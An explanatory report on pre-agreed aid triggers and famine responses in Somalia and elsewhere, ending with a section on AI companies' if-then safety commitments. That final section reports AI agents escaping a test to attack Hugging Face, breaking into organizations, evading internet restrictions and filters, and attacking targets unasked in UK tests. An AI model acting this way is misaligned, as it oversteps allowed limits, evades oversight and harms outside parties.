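Pople and colleagues argue that forecasts in Bangladesh are accurate enough for early payment to be worth the errors. The Jamuna is a large river with good upstream measurements, and the trigger needed forecasts only five to ten days ahead. But FEWS NET's projections for Somalia are made several months ahead and match the later assessment about 60% of the time.

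### From floods to famine

The flood studies measured meals, coping, mood and possessions, and none was designed to measure deaths. Balana and colleagues say randomised trials are lacking in emergencies partly because it is hard to justify assigning people to a comparison group when their lives are at stake. This objection is stronger when there is good reason to expect early aid to save lives, which makes it hard to test that effect by experiment.

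The results are still indirectly relevant to famine, because families who eat more often and keep their animals are further from starvation. The deaths in Somalia in 2011 followed months of missed meals and sold livestock. But two weeks' worth of food money cannot feed a family through a famine that lasts most of a year. Many people in 2011 also died of measles and cholera, against which cash alone offers little protection.

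The conditions that made the schemes work in Bangladesh would also be hard to reproduce in a famine. WFP had lists of poor households and could pay them by phone within days. Local markets were well connected to the rest of the country, so the sudden increase in cash probably had little effect on prices. In southern Somalia in 2011, agencies disagreed about whether traders could bring in enough grain, and al-Shabaab decided who could work where.

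For famine, the case for acting early depends more on how hunger develops and how long aid takes to arrive than on these trials. The trials do weigh against the worry that early cash leaves people worse off later. Even in the disappointing Nigerian results, families paid before the flood ate about as well afterwards as those paid after it.

In all of these schemes, the trigger had also released the money and a disaster had followed. Triggers in other schemes fail, which can happen when they miss a disaster, respond too late, or lose the data they need.

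### A model that missed the drought

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer set up by the African Union. The premium was about $4.7 million. ARC would pay if its computer model estimated that drought had affected enough people, so nobody would have to inspect fields or argue about losses.

Malawi's president declared the drought a national disaster in April 2016, and about 6.5 million people eventually needed food aid. The model estimated that the drought affected around 21,000 people, far too few to trigger a payment.

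Like Niger's trigger, ARC's model compared the water available to a crop with the water the crop needed. Its calculations assumed that farmers had planted a maize variety that takes four months or more to ripen, but surveys after the harvest found that many had switched to one that ripens in about three. The two varieties need water in different weeks, so a dry spell that ruins one can do much less damage to the other. As a result, the model could misestimate the harvest even with accurate rainfall data.

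Insurers call this basis risk, the risk that a trigger does not match what happens to people. It can leave a government worse off than if it had bought no insurance. Suppose a country pays $5 million a year for ten years and suffers two droughts, each of which should bring a payout of $25 million. If the trigger detects both, the country gets back the $50 million it paid. If it misses one, the country gets back only half, and faces the missed drought with $5 million less than if it had not paid that year's premium.

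After the surveys, ARC corrected the model and agreed to pay $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the disaster declaration, and came to about $1.25 for each person who needed food. In 2017, the charity ActionAid argued that Malawi would have done better to spend the premium on help for its farmers.

ARC's defenders reply that it found the error in Malawi and paid, and that its policies have worked elsewhere. After the rains failed in the Sahel in 2014, it paid about $26 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania in early 2015. The correction in Malawi is reassuring about ARC's good faith but less reassuring about the trigger, because Malawi was paid as a result of people checking the fields and persuading the insurer that its model was wrong. The policy was supposed to replace that kind of slow argument.

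Designers can reduce basis risk by asking farmers each season what they have planted. They can also add a second measurement that can release the money, as OCHA does with vegetation in Chad, although this makes insurance more expensive.

### Conditions that only a disaster can meet

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility measured roughly the right thing, but its conditions for paying out were too strict. The Bank created it after money arrived late in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors, who received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an epidemic met those conditions. The Bank would then give that money to poor countries.

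For Ebola, the insurance paid out only if there were at least 250 deaths and the disease spread to a second country and killed at least 20 people there. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. Only a handful died in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund within the facility, over which officials had more discretion, provided about $60 million.

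Covid-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. The rules required 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak and set minimums for deaths and case growth. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Covid-19 triggered the insurance on 17 April, 11 weeks later, and 64 of the poorest countries shared about $196 million, an average of $3 million each.

Each extra condition makes a false alarm less likely and a miss more likely. If a facility has three unrelated conditions and a serious epidemic has an 80% chance of meeting each one, the epidemic has only a 51% chance of meeting all three.

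The conditions were strict partly because investors wanted rules they could verify and a low chance of losing their money. A looser trigger would have required the Bank to pay them more interest. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the facility required too many deaths before it paid out, when a small sum spent early could stop an outbreak. The Bank replied that the insurance was meant for epidemics that crossed borders, and that the cash fund was for the others. The Bank later abandoned plans for a successor to the facility.

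The Bank's facility had money ready and could pay it automatically, but its trigger required deaths before any money was released. Donors had made the same mistake in Somalia in 2011, when they waited for evidence of deaths.

### When the data stop

A trigger also depends on someone continuing to produce the data. When the US government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, FEWS NET shut down for months. A plan that relied only on its projections, issued every four months, could have missed up to two rounds of them.

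A missing projection can have the same effect as a favorable one. If a fund pays when the projected share of people in crisis passes 20%, and nobody publishes a projection, the fund pays nothing, even though drought or war may be making conditions worse.

Somalia's CERF framework does not appear to have been in force in 2025, so the shutdown is not known to have blocked a payment there. But it exposed a weakness in the framework, which relied on FEWS NET and FSNAU. The US had helped to fund both monitors, so a single US decision could have damaged both the main source and its backup.

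A plan that switches from FEWS NET's projections to the IPC's can't simply keep the same threshold, because in parts of Somalia the IPC's projections reach the worst phases much less often. The plan should name its backup source in advance and give it a separate, tested threshold. It should also set out what happens if both sources fail, for example that officials must meet within a week and decide on the evidence they have.

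### How much money is arranged in advance?

Most aid still depends on decisions made after a crisis has begun. The Centre for Disaster Protection has estimated that around 2% or less of international crisis finance was arranged in advance in the early 2020s. Even if triggers worked perfectly, nearly all of the money would remain subject to the same delays as in 2011.

The share is larger at CERF. By mid-November 2025, its payments under its frameworks came to about 9% of its projected income for the year, and it had promised more than three times what it had paid. Money promised for a drought is spent only if the drought comes, so the total paid understates how much is ready.

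Critics can fairly say that such small sums would not have prevented a famine on the scale of 2011. Defenders answer that the sums are small because donors have been slow to commit, and that this is a reason to expand the schemes. Their argument is convincing for floods, where forecasts are reliable and there is good evidence of benefit. But a large expansion for drought in Somalia would mean relying on triggers that have been activated only twice and whose effect nobody has measured.

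Pople and colleagues defend triggers against the charge of wasting money by pointing out that if a flood does not come, the cash still goes to poor households, most of whom spend it on food. This makes false alarms less costly, though not free. The argument works better for cash than for sandbags or livestock feed.

Supporters' best reply is that triggers should be compared with what officials do without them. The African Risk Capacity (ARC) model missed a drought in Malawi, but in 2011 donors with full discretion and months of warnings waited until famine had been declared. When a trigger fails, people can at least check the written rule against what happened and correct it.

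That reply is weaker if a trigger makes officials less willing to act on other evidence. A government that has bought insurance may assume it is covered, and a donor may treat an unmet threshold as proof that nothing is wrong. One remedy is to let officials release money when the trigger has missed a crisis, but not withhold it once the trigger has been met. OCHA used its discretion to release money in this way in Somalia in 2020, and ARC did the same in Malawi, though far too late for the lean season.

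## Were Somalia's later famine warnings answered in time?

Pre-agreed triggers have released only a small part of Somalia's aid, so the response to later warnings has depended mainly on donors' discretion. Somalia came close to famine in 2017 and 2022, and analysts found areas of the south at risk again in 2026. Donors gave large sums in 2017 and 2022 without waiting for a famine declaration, but in 2022 most of the money came too late to prevent tens of thousands of deaths. In 2026 they gave far less, and better rain did much to reduce the risk of famine, as aid had in 2022.

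### 2017: more money without a declaration

Humanitarian funding for Somalia rose from about $0.7 billion in 2016 to $1.3 billion in 2017, according to UN data in *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia* (Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2025). UN agencies and charities commissioned this evaluation from a German think tank, mainly to study the drought of 2021–23, but it is also useful for comparing that drought with the previous one.

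In 2011, funding surged after the famine declaration. In 2017, donors nearly doubled their funding although nobody declared a famine, so they responded at an earlier stage of the crisis, but annual totals don't show how many months earlier. The evidence on speed is indirect and comes from BRCiS, which monitored malnutrition and deaths in camps for displaced people and judged the 2022 response "slower and more lethargic" than the one in 2017.

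It is hard to say how much credit the 2017 response deserves. Aid increased and there was no famine, but that could also be because the crisis was less severe than in 2011. Researchers cited by Steets and colleagues put the death toll of 2017–18 below that of 2022–23. Yet in the camps that BRCiS monitored, the death rate peaked higher in 2017, so the earlier crisis seems to have been shorter but more severe at its peak. These comparisons do not show how many lives the response saved.

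Minority groups suffered most in the 2011 famine, but the aid plans for 2016–17 did not mention minority clans.

### 2022: when the money came

The next drought lasted through five poor or failed rainy seasons. After the third, at the end of 2021, aid agencies published a drought plan for 3.2 million people. The March to May rains of 2022 were the furthest below normal on record. In June, the agencies published a famine prevention plan, which reported 7.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, including 213,000 in Phase 5.

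In August 2022, the IPC projected famine for October to December in Baidoa and Burhakaba districts and among displaced people in Baidoa. The Famine Review Committee, independent experts who check the IPC's famine findings, endorsed the projection. This was a stronger warning than any in 2011, when no alert before the declaration called famine the most likely outcome.

Steets and colleagues give dates for the main payments, which are easiest to judge alongside the projection.

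| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | CERF gives $27m, including the $20m released by its trigger |
| November 2021 | CERF and a pooled fund for Somalia give $14m |
| Early 2022 | USAID gives $429m |
| June 2022 | The World Bank adds $143m to the government's programme of support for poor households |
| July 2022 | USAID gives $476m |
| August 2022 | The IPC projects famine |
| Late 2022 | USAID gives $411m |

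USAID committed $905 million, more than two-thirds of its total for 2022, before the IPC projected famine. That is a clear improvement on 2011. But the first large sum from the US came about a year after CERF's first payments, at about the time the death rate began to rise in January 2022. Most aid workers interviewed for the evaluation thought aid expanded too late, and that earlier aid to rural areas could have saved livestock and kept some families from leaving home.

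Agencies then needed months to turn the money into aid. In Burhakaba, food assistance reached 6% of its intended recipients in the first quarter of 2022, 43% in the third, and all of them only in the fourth, the quarter for which the IPC had projected famine.

People in the affected communities viewed the timing more favorably. Many said the aid took a long time to come, but about 90% of the community members interviewed individually said it came at the right time for their community's needs. They may have meant that it came when they needed it most, which is compatible with the aid workers' view that it should have come earlier.

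The response was also large partly because aid budgets had grown around the world, as donors expected the war in Ukraine to push up food prices. Interviewees said this growth made the increases for Somalia possible and influenced their timing. The US provided well over half of the year's total of about $2.4 billion. The response therefore shows that large sums can make a famine declaration unnecessary as a signal, but it does not show that donors as a group had learned to act on warnings.

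### Why famine did not follow

In December 2022, the Famine Review Committee found that conditions had not reached the famine thresholds. Steets and colleagues give three reasons: much more aid, a drought less severe than forecasters had expected, and steadier prices for most goods except water. They do not separate the effects of the three, but they conclude that without the aid, tens of thousands more people would have died, "if not hundreds of thousands".

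The lower figure is easier to believe. Agencies reported treating nearly 500,000 severely malnourished children in 2022, or about 42,000 a month, compared with 9,000 in August 2011. If treatment prevented the death of one child in 20, it saved about 25,000 lives. To save 100,000 lives, it would have had to prevent the death of one in five. Food and cash saved lives too, so the full effect could be larger. The evaluators said that estimating what would have happened without aid was beyond their scope.

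The agencies' own figures are also uncertain. One UN dataset shows food aid reaching 4.2 million people in 2022 and another shows 6.2 million, and the evaluators could not reconcile them.

Humanitarian access had improved in some respects since 2011. Donor governments had exempted humanitarian work from parts of their counter-terrorism rules, and very few aid workers still described those rules as an obstacle. Al-Shabaab was more willing to let people leave its territory to look for aid nearby, apparently because the drought was hurting its own supporters. Agencies set up delivery points close to its territory, and some charities sent cash by phone to people registered by trusted local contacts.

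But the UN still did not negotiate with al-Shabaab, and agencies delivered the vast majority of aid in areas the government held. A programme by WFP, UNICEF and the World Health Organization reached 290,000 people in hard-to-reach districts in 2022, a small share of the 7.1 million going hungry. Many others had to leave home to get help.

Aid drew people to crowded camps where water and toilets were scarce. In October 2022, only 43% of the camps surveyed in Baidoa had access to water. Food programmes received 59% of the year's funding, while water and sanitation programmes had received 28% of the funding they needed by year's end. Among displaced children under five in and around Mogadishu, diarrhoeal diseases were the leading cause of death, followed by pneumonia and measles. Epidemics had also killed many people in 2011, so agencies had reason to expect deaths from disease.

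Agencies also added few safeguards against theft and diversion during the rapid expansion, and many staff misread the policy of acting with "no regrets" as permission to accept more risk of every kind. After serious reports of diversion in 2023, the UN ordered an investigation and the agencies began reforms. Donors who had worried about diversion in 2010 were right to think that moving quickly makes it harder to control.

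Agencies did better at reaching minority clans. They worked with minority rights groups to find people who had been left out. In one trial, about 90% of the household heads referred for help did not appear in WFP's large register of aid recipients, which suggests that most had never received food aid before. The trial also shows that a large programme can easily miss the people most likely to die.

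### Does avoiding a famine declaration count as success?

An estimated 74,700 more people died in Somalia in 2022 and 2023 than would have died without the crisis, including about 57,000 children under five. The estimate comes from unpublished research for UNICEF and the World Health Organization, which Steets and colleagues report. It assumes that death rates would otherwise have followed their pattern before 2017. Using 2020 as the baseline instead gives a higher toll.

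This is less than a third of the 258,000 deaths estimated for the 2011 famine. The ratio is rough because the two studies cover different areas and periods and assume different normal death rates, but the gap is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

A country can lose this many people without a famine because the thresholds are based on death rates in particular places. The 74,700 deaths amount to about 102 a day for two years. If they had all occurred in a population of about 790,000, on top of the usual death rate for southern Somalia, that population would have been at the famine threshold for deaths for the full two years. Spread across the whole country, they barely change the average death rate.

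In December 2022, the Famine Review Committee warned against treating the absence of famine as an improvement. It described "a continuation of an extremely serious situation", and excess deaths continued until at least the end of 2023. By then, funding had fallen to about $1.3 billion. A donor who judged the response by whether famine had been declared could have concluded a year too early that the work was finished.

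The 2022 response was a success compared with 2011, because fewer people died and donors did not wait for a famine declaration, but it was poor compared with what agencies might have achieved if the large sums had come in 2021. An estimate of excess deaths can help readers decide between these judgements, but the fact that no famine was declared cannot.

### 2026: a larger warning and a smaller response

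In February 2026, the IPC projected that 6.5 million Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse by March, up from 3.4 million in early 2025, according to Anews' *6.5M people in Somalia expected to face acute food insecurity* (2026). Two rainy seasons had failed, and the last main cereal harvest was 83% below its long-term average. Associated Press' *UN data shows 6.5 million people in Somalia at risk* (2026) reported that even average rains from April to June would leave 5.5 million people in crisis later in the year.

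The 2026 warnings were clear. WFP's emergency director said that Somalia was following a path similar to earlier severe food crises and warned that WFP might have to stop its food aid, according to WAM's *UN warns of 'catastrophic' hunger crisis in Somalia as funding dries up* (2026). allAfrica's *One-Third of Somalis to Face Hunger in March* (2026) reported that FAO had received $6 million of the $85 million it needed.

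The agencies had already reduced the number of people they aimed to help, from 7.6 million in 2022 to 2.4 million in their 2026 appeal, which asked for $852 million. Even if fully funded, the appeal would have covered little more than a third of the people in crisis, so a donor looking only at the share funded would have underestimated how many people were going without aid.

By mid-May 2026, donors had given $160 million, according to UN data reported by Reuters, compared with $531 million in all of 2025 and $2.38 billion in 2022. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about $440 million, or $73 for each of the 6 million people then in crisis, compared with about $335 per person in crisis in 2022. The gap is very large, although the 2026 figure is only a guide because funding rarely arrives evenly over a year.

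The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Crisis hunger levels worsen in Somalia* (2026) reported that staple food prices had also risen by 50%, and fuel prices by 150%, since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war on Iran. At those prices, the same cash buys a third less food.

On 14 May, analysts found the farming and herding areas of Burhakaba at risk of famine if the rains failed, prices kept rising and aid did not expand, according to FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026). Nationwide, nearly 1.9 million people were in Phase 4, a number that had tripled in less than a year according to UN Somalia (2026).

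The IPC reported that aid had increased significantly for April to June, but it still covered only 12% of people in crisis, or about 720,000. In January, agencies had reached 17% of a smaller group of 4.8 million, or about 820,000. The increase therefore seems to have been from a very low point after January, rather than from January's level.

### How the risk receded

Burhakaba did not fall into famine. By September, child malnutrition there had improved because of both the Gu rains and more aid to the district, according to FAO's *Hunger and malnutrition crises persist in Somalia*, a joint release by the government and the UN. The government and the UN had an interest in crediting the aid, but their explanation is plausible because agencies can protect one small district with money that would make little difference to a whole country.

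The rain probably mattered more for the south as a whole. In May, the season looked worse than analysts had assumed. But the south's Gu cereal harvest was 32% above the long-term average, according to a UN outlook reported by Shorouk News (2026). In the north-west, crop production was 76% below average.

In September, the IPC warned of floods from October to December, when it expected heavy rain linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It projected that 5.4 million people would be in Phase 3 or worse, including nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa in Phase 5. Famine could occur among the displaced people there if the floods were worse than expected and drove more people from their homes. This finding relied on data from April, so analysts planned to collect new evidence in October.

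In November, the IPC withdrew the risk finding because the worst-case floods and displacement had not happened. It no longer expected anyone in Baidoa to be in Phase 5, although the displaced people there remained in Phase 4. The national projection fell only slightly, to 5.3 million.

The IPC had never called famine the most likely outcome, so the warning was not necessarily a false alarm. The change is also weak evidence about the aid response, because aid doesn't prevent floods.

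The death toll is still unclear. Action Against Hunger's *Somalia faces deepening hunger crisis as risk of famine emerges in Burhakaba* (2026) reported a significant rise in severely malnourished children admitted to its treatment centres. The IPC expects 1.92 million children to be acutely malnourished between July 2026 and June 2027, 437,000 of them severely. For the same months of 2022–23, it expected about 1.8 million, including 500,000 severe cases. The expected need for treatment was therefore close to that of the last drought, but funding was about a fifth of its 2022 level.

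### What explains the differences?

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2026, to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close to famine | Came close, none declared | Famine projected in two districts, thresholds not reached | Risk of famine found in Burhakaba, then Baidoa, and both receded |
| Funding the year before | $0.7bn | $1.1bn | $0.5bn |
| Funding that year | $1.3bn | $2.4bn | $0.16bn by mid-May |
| Timing of the money | No declaration needed | Most US money before the famine projection, but after a year of warnings | No surge by mid-May |
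| Access | More attacks on aid workers than in 2022–23 | Fewer legal obstacles, but little aid inside al-Shabaab's territory | Fighting disrupted roads and markets in the south |
| Outcome | Fewer excess deaths than in 2022–23, but a higher peak in monitored camps | 74,700 excess deaths over two years | 1.92 million children expected to be acutely malnourished by mid-2027 |

Analysts gave clear warnings in both 2022 and 2026, but donors responded very differently, so the quality of the warnings explains little of the difference. FEWS NET had lost months of work in 2025, but it was publishing again by the time of the Burhakaba finding, and the February projection was clear enough for anyone setting a budget.

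Triggers explain even less, because the $20 million that CERF's trigger released in 2021 was less than 1% of what donors gave the following year. That money came early, unlike the larger sums, but the agreement did not oblige other donors to follow.

Access probably helps explain why 2022 turned out better than 2011. Families could leave al-Shabaab's territory more easily, agencies could send cash by phone, and fewer aid workers feared prosecution. Access explains less well why aid shrank so much between 2022 and 2026. Agencies warned in 2026 that they would run out of money, and the Associated Press reported that funding cuts had already forced them to reduce or suspend programmes.

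The total money available best explains the size of each response. In 2022, aid budgets were growing and the US paid for more than half of the response. By 2026, the US and other donors had cut foreign aid, and they did not reverse the cuts even though the forecast was worse than the previous year's. Bailey's argument that politics outweighs officials' fear of false alarms fits both years, since officials who are willing to act on a forecast still need a budget.

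Rainfall best explains why famine did not follow such a small response in 2026. Good rain in the south removed one of the three conditions behind the Burhakaba finding, and the floods forecast in the second warning were less severe than feared. In 2022 the rains kept failing, so aid must have done more to prevent famine, even if the drought was milder than forecast.

Three crises are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, especially since several changed at once. Between 2011 and 2022, for example, funding grew, the law changed, al-Shabaab relaxed some of its restrictions and agencies switched largely to cash. Comparing districts within one crisis could separate some of these effects, but in 2022 aid grew by similar amounts in priority districts and elsewhere, and the records of who received it were unreliable.

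The response has also not been tested against the most worrying combination, a long drought like that of 2022 with funding like that of 2026. Burhakaba would have come closest if the Gu rains had failed. According to Shorouk News, FAO and WFP expect hunger in Somalia to worsen again between December 2026 and May 2027. They rank the country among the five most worrying in the world.

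## What are if-then commitments on AI risk, and have they been kept?

Some AI companies have made promises that, like aid agencies' triggers, tie an action to a condition written down in advance. An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if an AI model shows a stated dangerous capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place, and will stop work or release until it does. Since 2025, companies have generally added safeguards when a model came near one of their capability thresholds. The promise to stop has a weaker record. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew its version in February 2026, and most of the pauses companies made followed incidents rather than a model reaching a threshold.

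Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he has a stake in much of what follows.

### The weapons adviser

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make them, and fewer still would want to. An AI model that could coach a beginner through the process, for instance by diagnosing problems from a photo, would give that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

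The tripwire is the capability named in the "if" part. In the example, a model reaches it when it can advise a malicious person well enough that they have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%. He has in mind someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If ten such people each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%.

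The "then" part requires the company to release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The company must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Security matters as much as refusals, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Even without the weights, users can often get around that training by jailbreaking the model, which means using carefully chosen prompts.

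A company that can't provide both safeguards should neither release nor store the model. A company that has finished training a model is already storing it, so it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

### Testing for the tripwire

In the ideal test, researchers would give beginners a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and see who managed to make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do equally difficult work with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the model to find out where advice helps most. These tests are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most companies relied on simpler ones, such as questions about biology.

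A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, companies can no longer show that a model is either safe or dangerous. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes preparing the hardest practical tests in advance. If a model passed those, the company should assume that it may well have the capability.

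Test results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. The model may do better with different prompts or more tools than its testers gave it, or it may have memorized the answers. Companies can leave a margin for error by adding safeguards when a model appears to be near the tripwire.

### Why promise before the danger is proven?

Karnofsky's main argument is that companies need time to prepare. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, and protecting model weights from skilled thieves could take years. A company that waited for proof of danger might have a dangerous model and no way to control it. An if-then commitment gives a company's staff a target to plan and hire for.

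If-then commitments also let people agree on a plan when they disagree about the danger. Someone who expects the capability soon also expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to do little more than testing. Companies can also try out rules that governments might later adopt.

Karnofsky accepts the objection that nobody has done the detailed analysis needed to choose the right thresholds. But he replies that companies aren't waiting for this analysis before building more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for it before planning safeguards.

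He would reserve tripwires for cases where safeguards are hard to build and the damage could run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company doesn't need a tripwire for a problem it can fix quickly and cheaply. His six candidate tripwires cover help with chemical and biological weapons (for beginners and for states), two kinds of cyberattack capability, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

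### What the companies promised

Three companies had published detailed frameworks by mid-2024. The table shows their main promises at the time, as Karnofsky describes them.

| Company | Condition | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model reaches the next capability threshold | Meet the next "AI Safety Level" (ASL), and pause development and release as needed to do so |
| OpenAI | Risk is still High or Critical after safeguards | No release at High, and no further development at Critical |
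| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" before safeguards are ready | Put release or development on hold, or add other measures such as earlier warning tests |

Google DeepMind's promise was the loosest, because the company could respond with something other than a pause and decided case by case which safeguards each level required. Sixteen companies had said they would publish similar frameworks by a summit in France in early 2025.

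The commitments also allowed exceptions. Karnofsky and METR had recommended a clause that would let a company continue if less careful competitors were pressing ahead, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to require safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

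### The first thresholds

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 while still uncertain how dangerous its newest model was, as its framework intended. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed little risk of helping someone build a weapon. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

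In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In February 2026, it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

Karnofsky believes that without something like the commitment, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks seeking help with weapons. The work needed many teams that had other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to neglect it. This is an insider's judgement, but he admits that he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

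The security promise was also ambiguous. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled employee with authorized access couldn't steal the weights, while others thought it didn't cover such people. Anthropic settled the question by narrowing the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. That revision took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company activated protections that met the narrower standard.

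### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version moved the strictest protections into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable.

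Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to have outside experts review the reports. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic publicly argued that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

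Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the design. The next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, seemed to require protecting model weights from state hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the matching capabilities within two years. He saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff considered the goal impossible, so it did little to motivate them.

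He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required Anthropic to slow down or stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but his admission is some of the best evidence available on how such commitments work in practice, because it comes from an insider and reflects poorly on the company.

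His last argument is that a pause might persuade nobody of the danger. There may be a long period when a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince outsiders that it is dangerous. If the company paused then, he expects the public would think it was raising a false alarm.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that the change broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In a second post, Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic won't follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

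The critics are more convincing on trust, because outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it would hurt the business. Karnofsky argues convincingly that the old levels were badly designed, but his evidence about pressure doesn't show that dropping the commitment to pause was the only remedy. Anthropic could have kept that commitment and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

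### Thresholds and incidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted or paused work in the following months.

| 2026 | Action | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on its Astra model that doesn't meet stricter controls | Threshold: it can't rule out Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Incident: its agents had attacked another company |
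| 31 August | Anthropic reports halting outside cyber tests and pausing riskier training for several weeks | Incidents: its models had broken into three organizations during tests |
| 1 September | OpenAI names GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical for cyberattacks and limits access to its full abilities | Threshold |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, and any use of tools, for its most capable models | Incident: an agent had evaded internet restrictions |
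| 28 September | News reports say OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes holding back the largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

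Astra is the clearest case of a threshold leading to the promised action. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had stopped internal work that didn't meet its strengthened controls, before it had decided that the model was at Critical. But this came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and that incident may have made OpenAI more cautious about the threshold.

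OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations from 3 September and then more widely. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, which is consistent with a rule that allows release once safeguards are adequate. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29% of simulated runs, the model attacked outside targets through software they relied on without being asked to, compared with 6% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This result supports the Critical rating but doesn't measure how well the filters work.

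News reports disagree about what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributes it to an agent that got around a filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done, not to a capability level specified in advance.

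GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit neatly into either category. According to Reuters, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given. Test results prompted the decision, as they would under an if-then commitment, but Reuters didn't link it to a named threshold.

### A threshold met in November

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company whose models improve much faster has less time to test each one and build safeguards for the next. Under the company's policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. According to its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had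 already revised this threshold once that year.

In that report, Anthropic judged that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's private data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval includes values both below and above the threshold of two.

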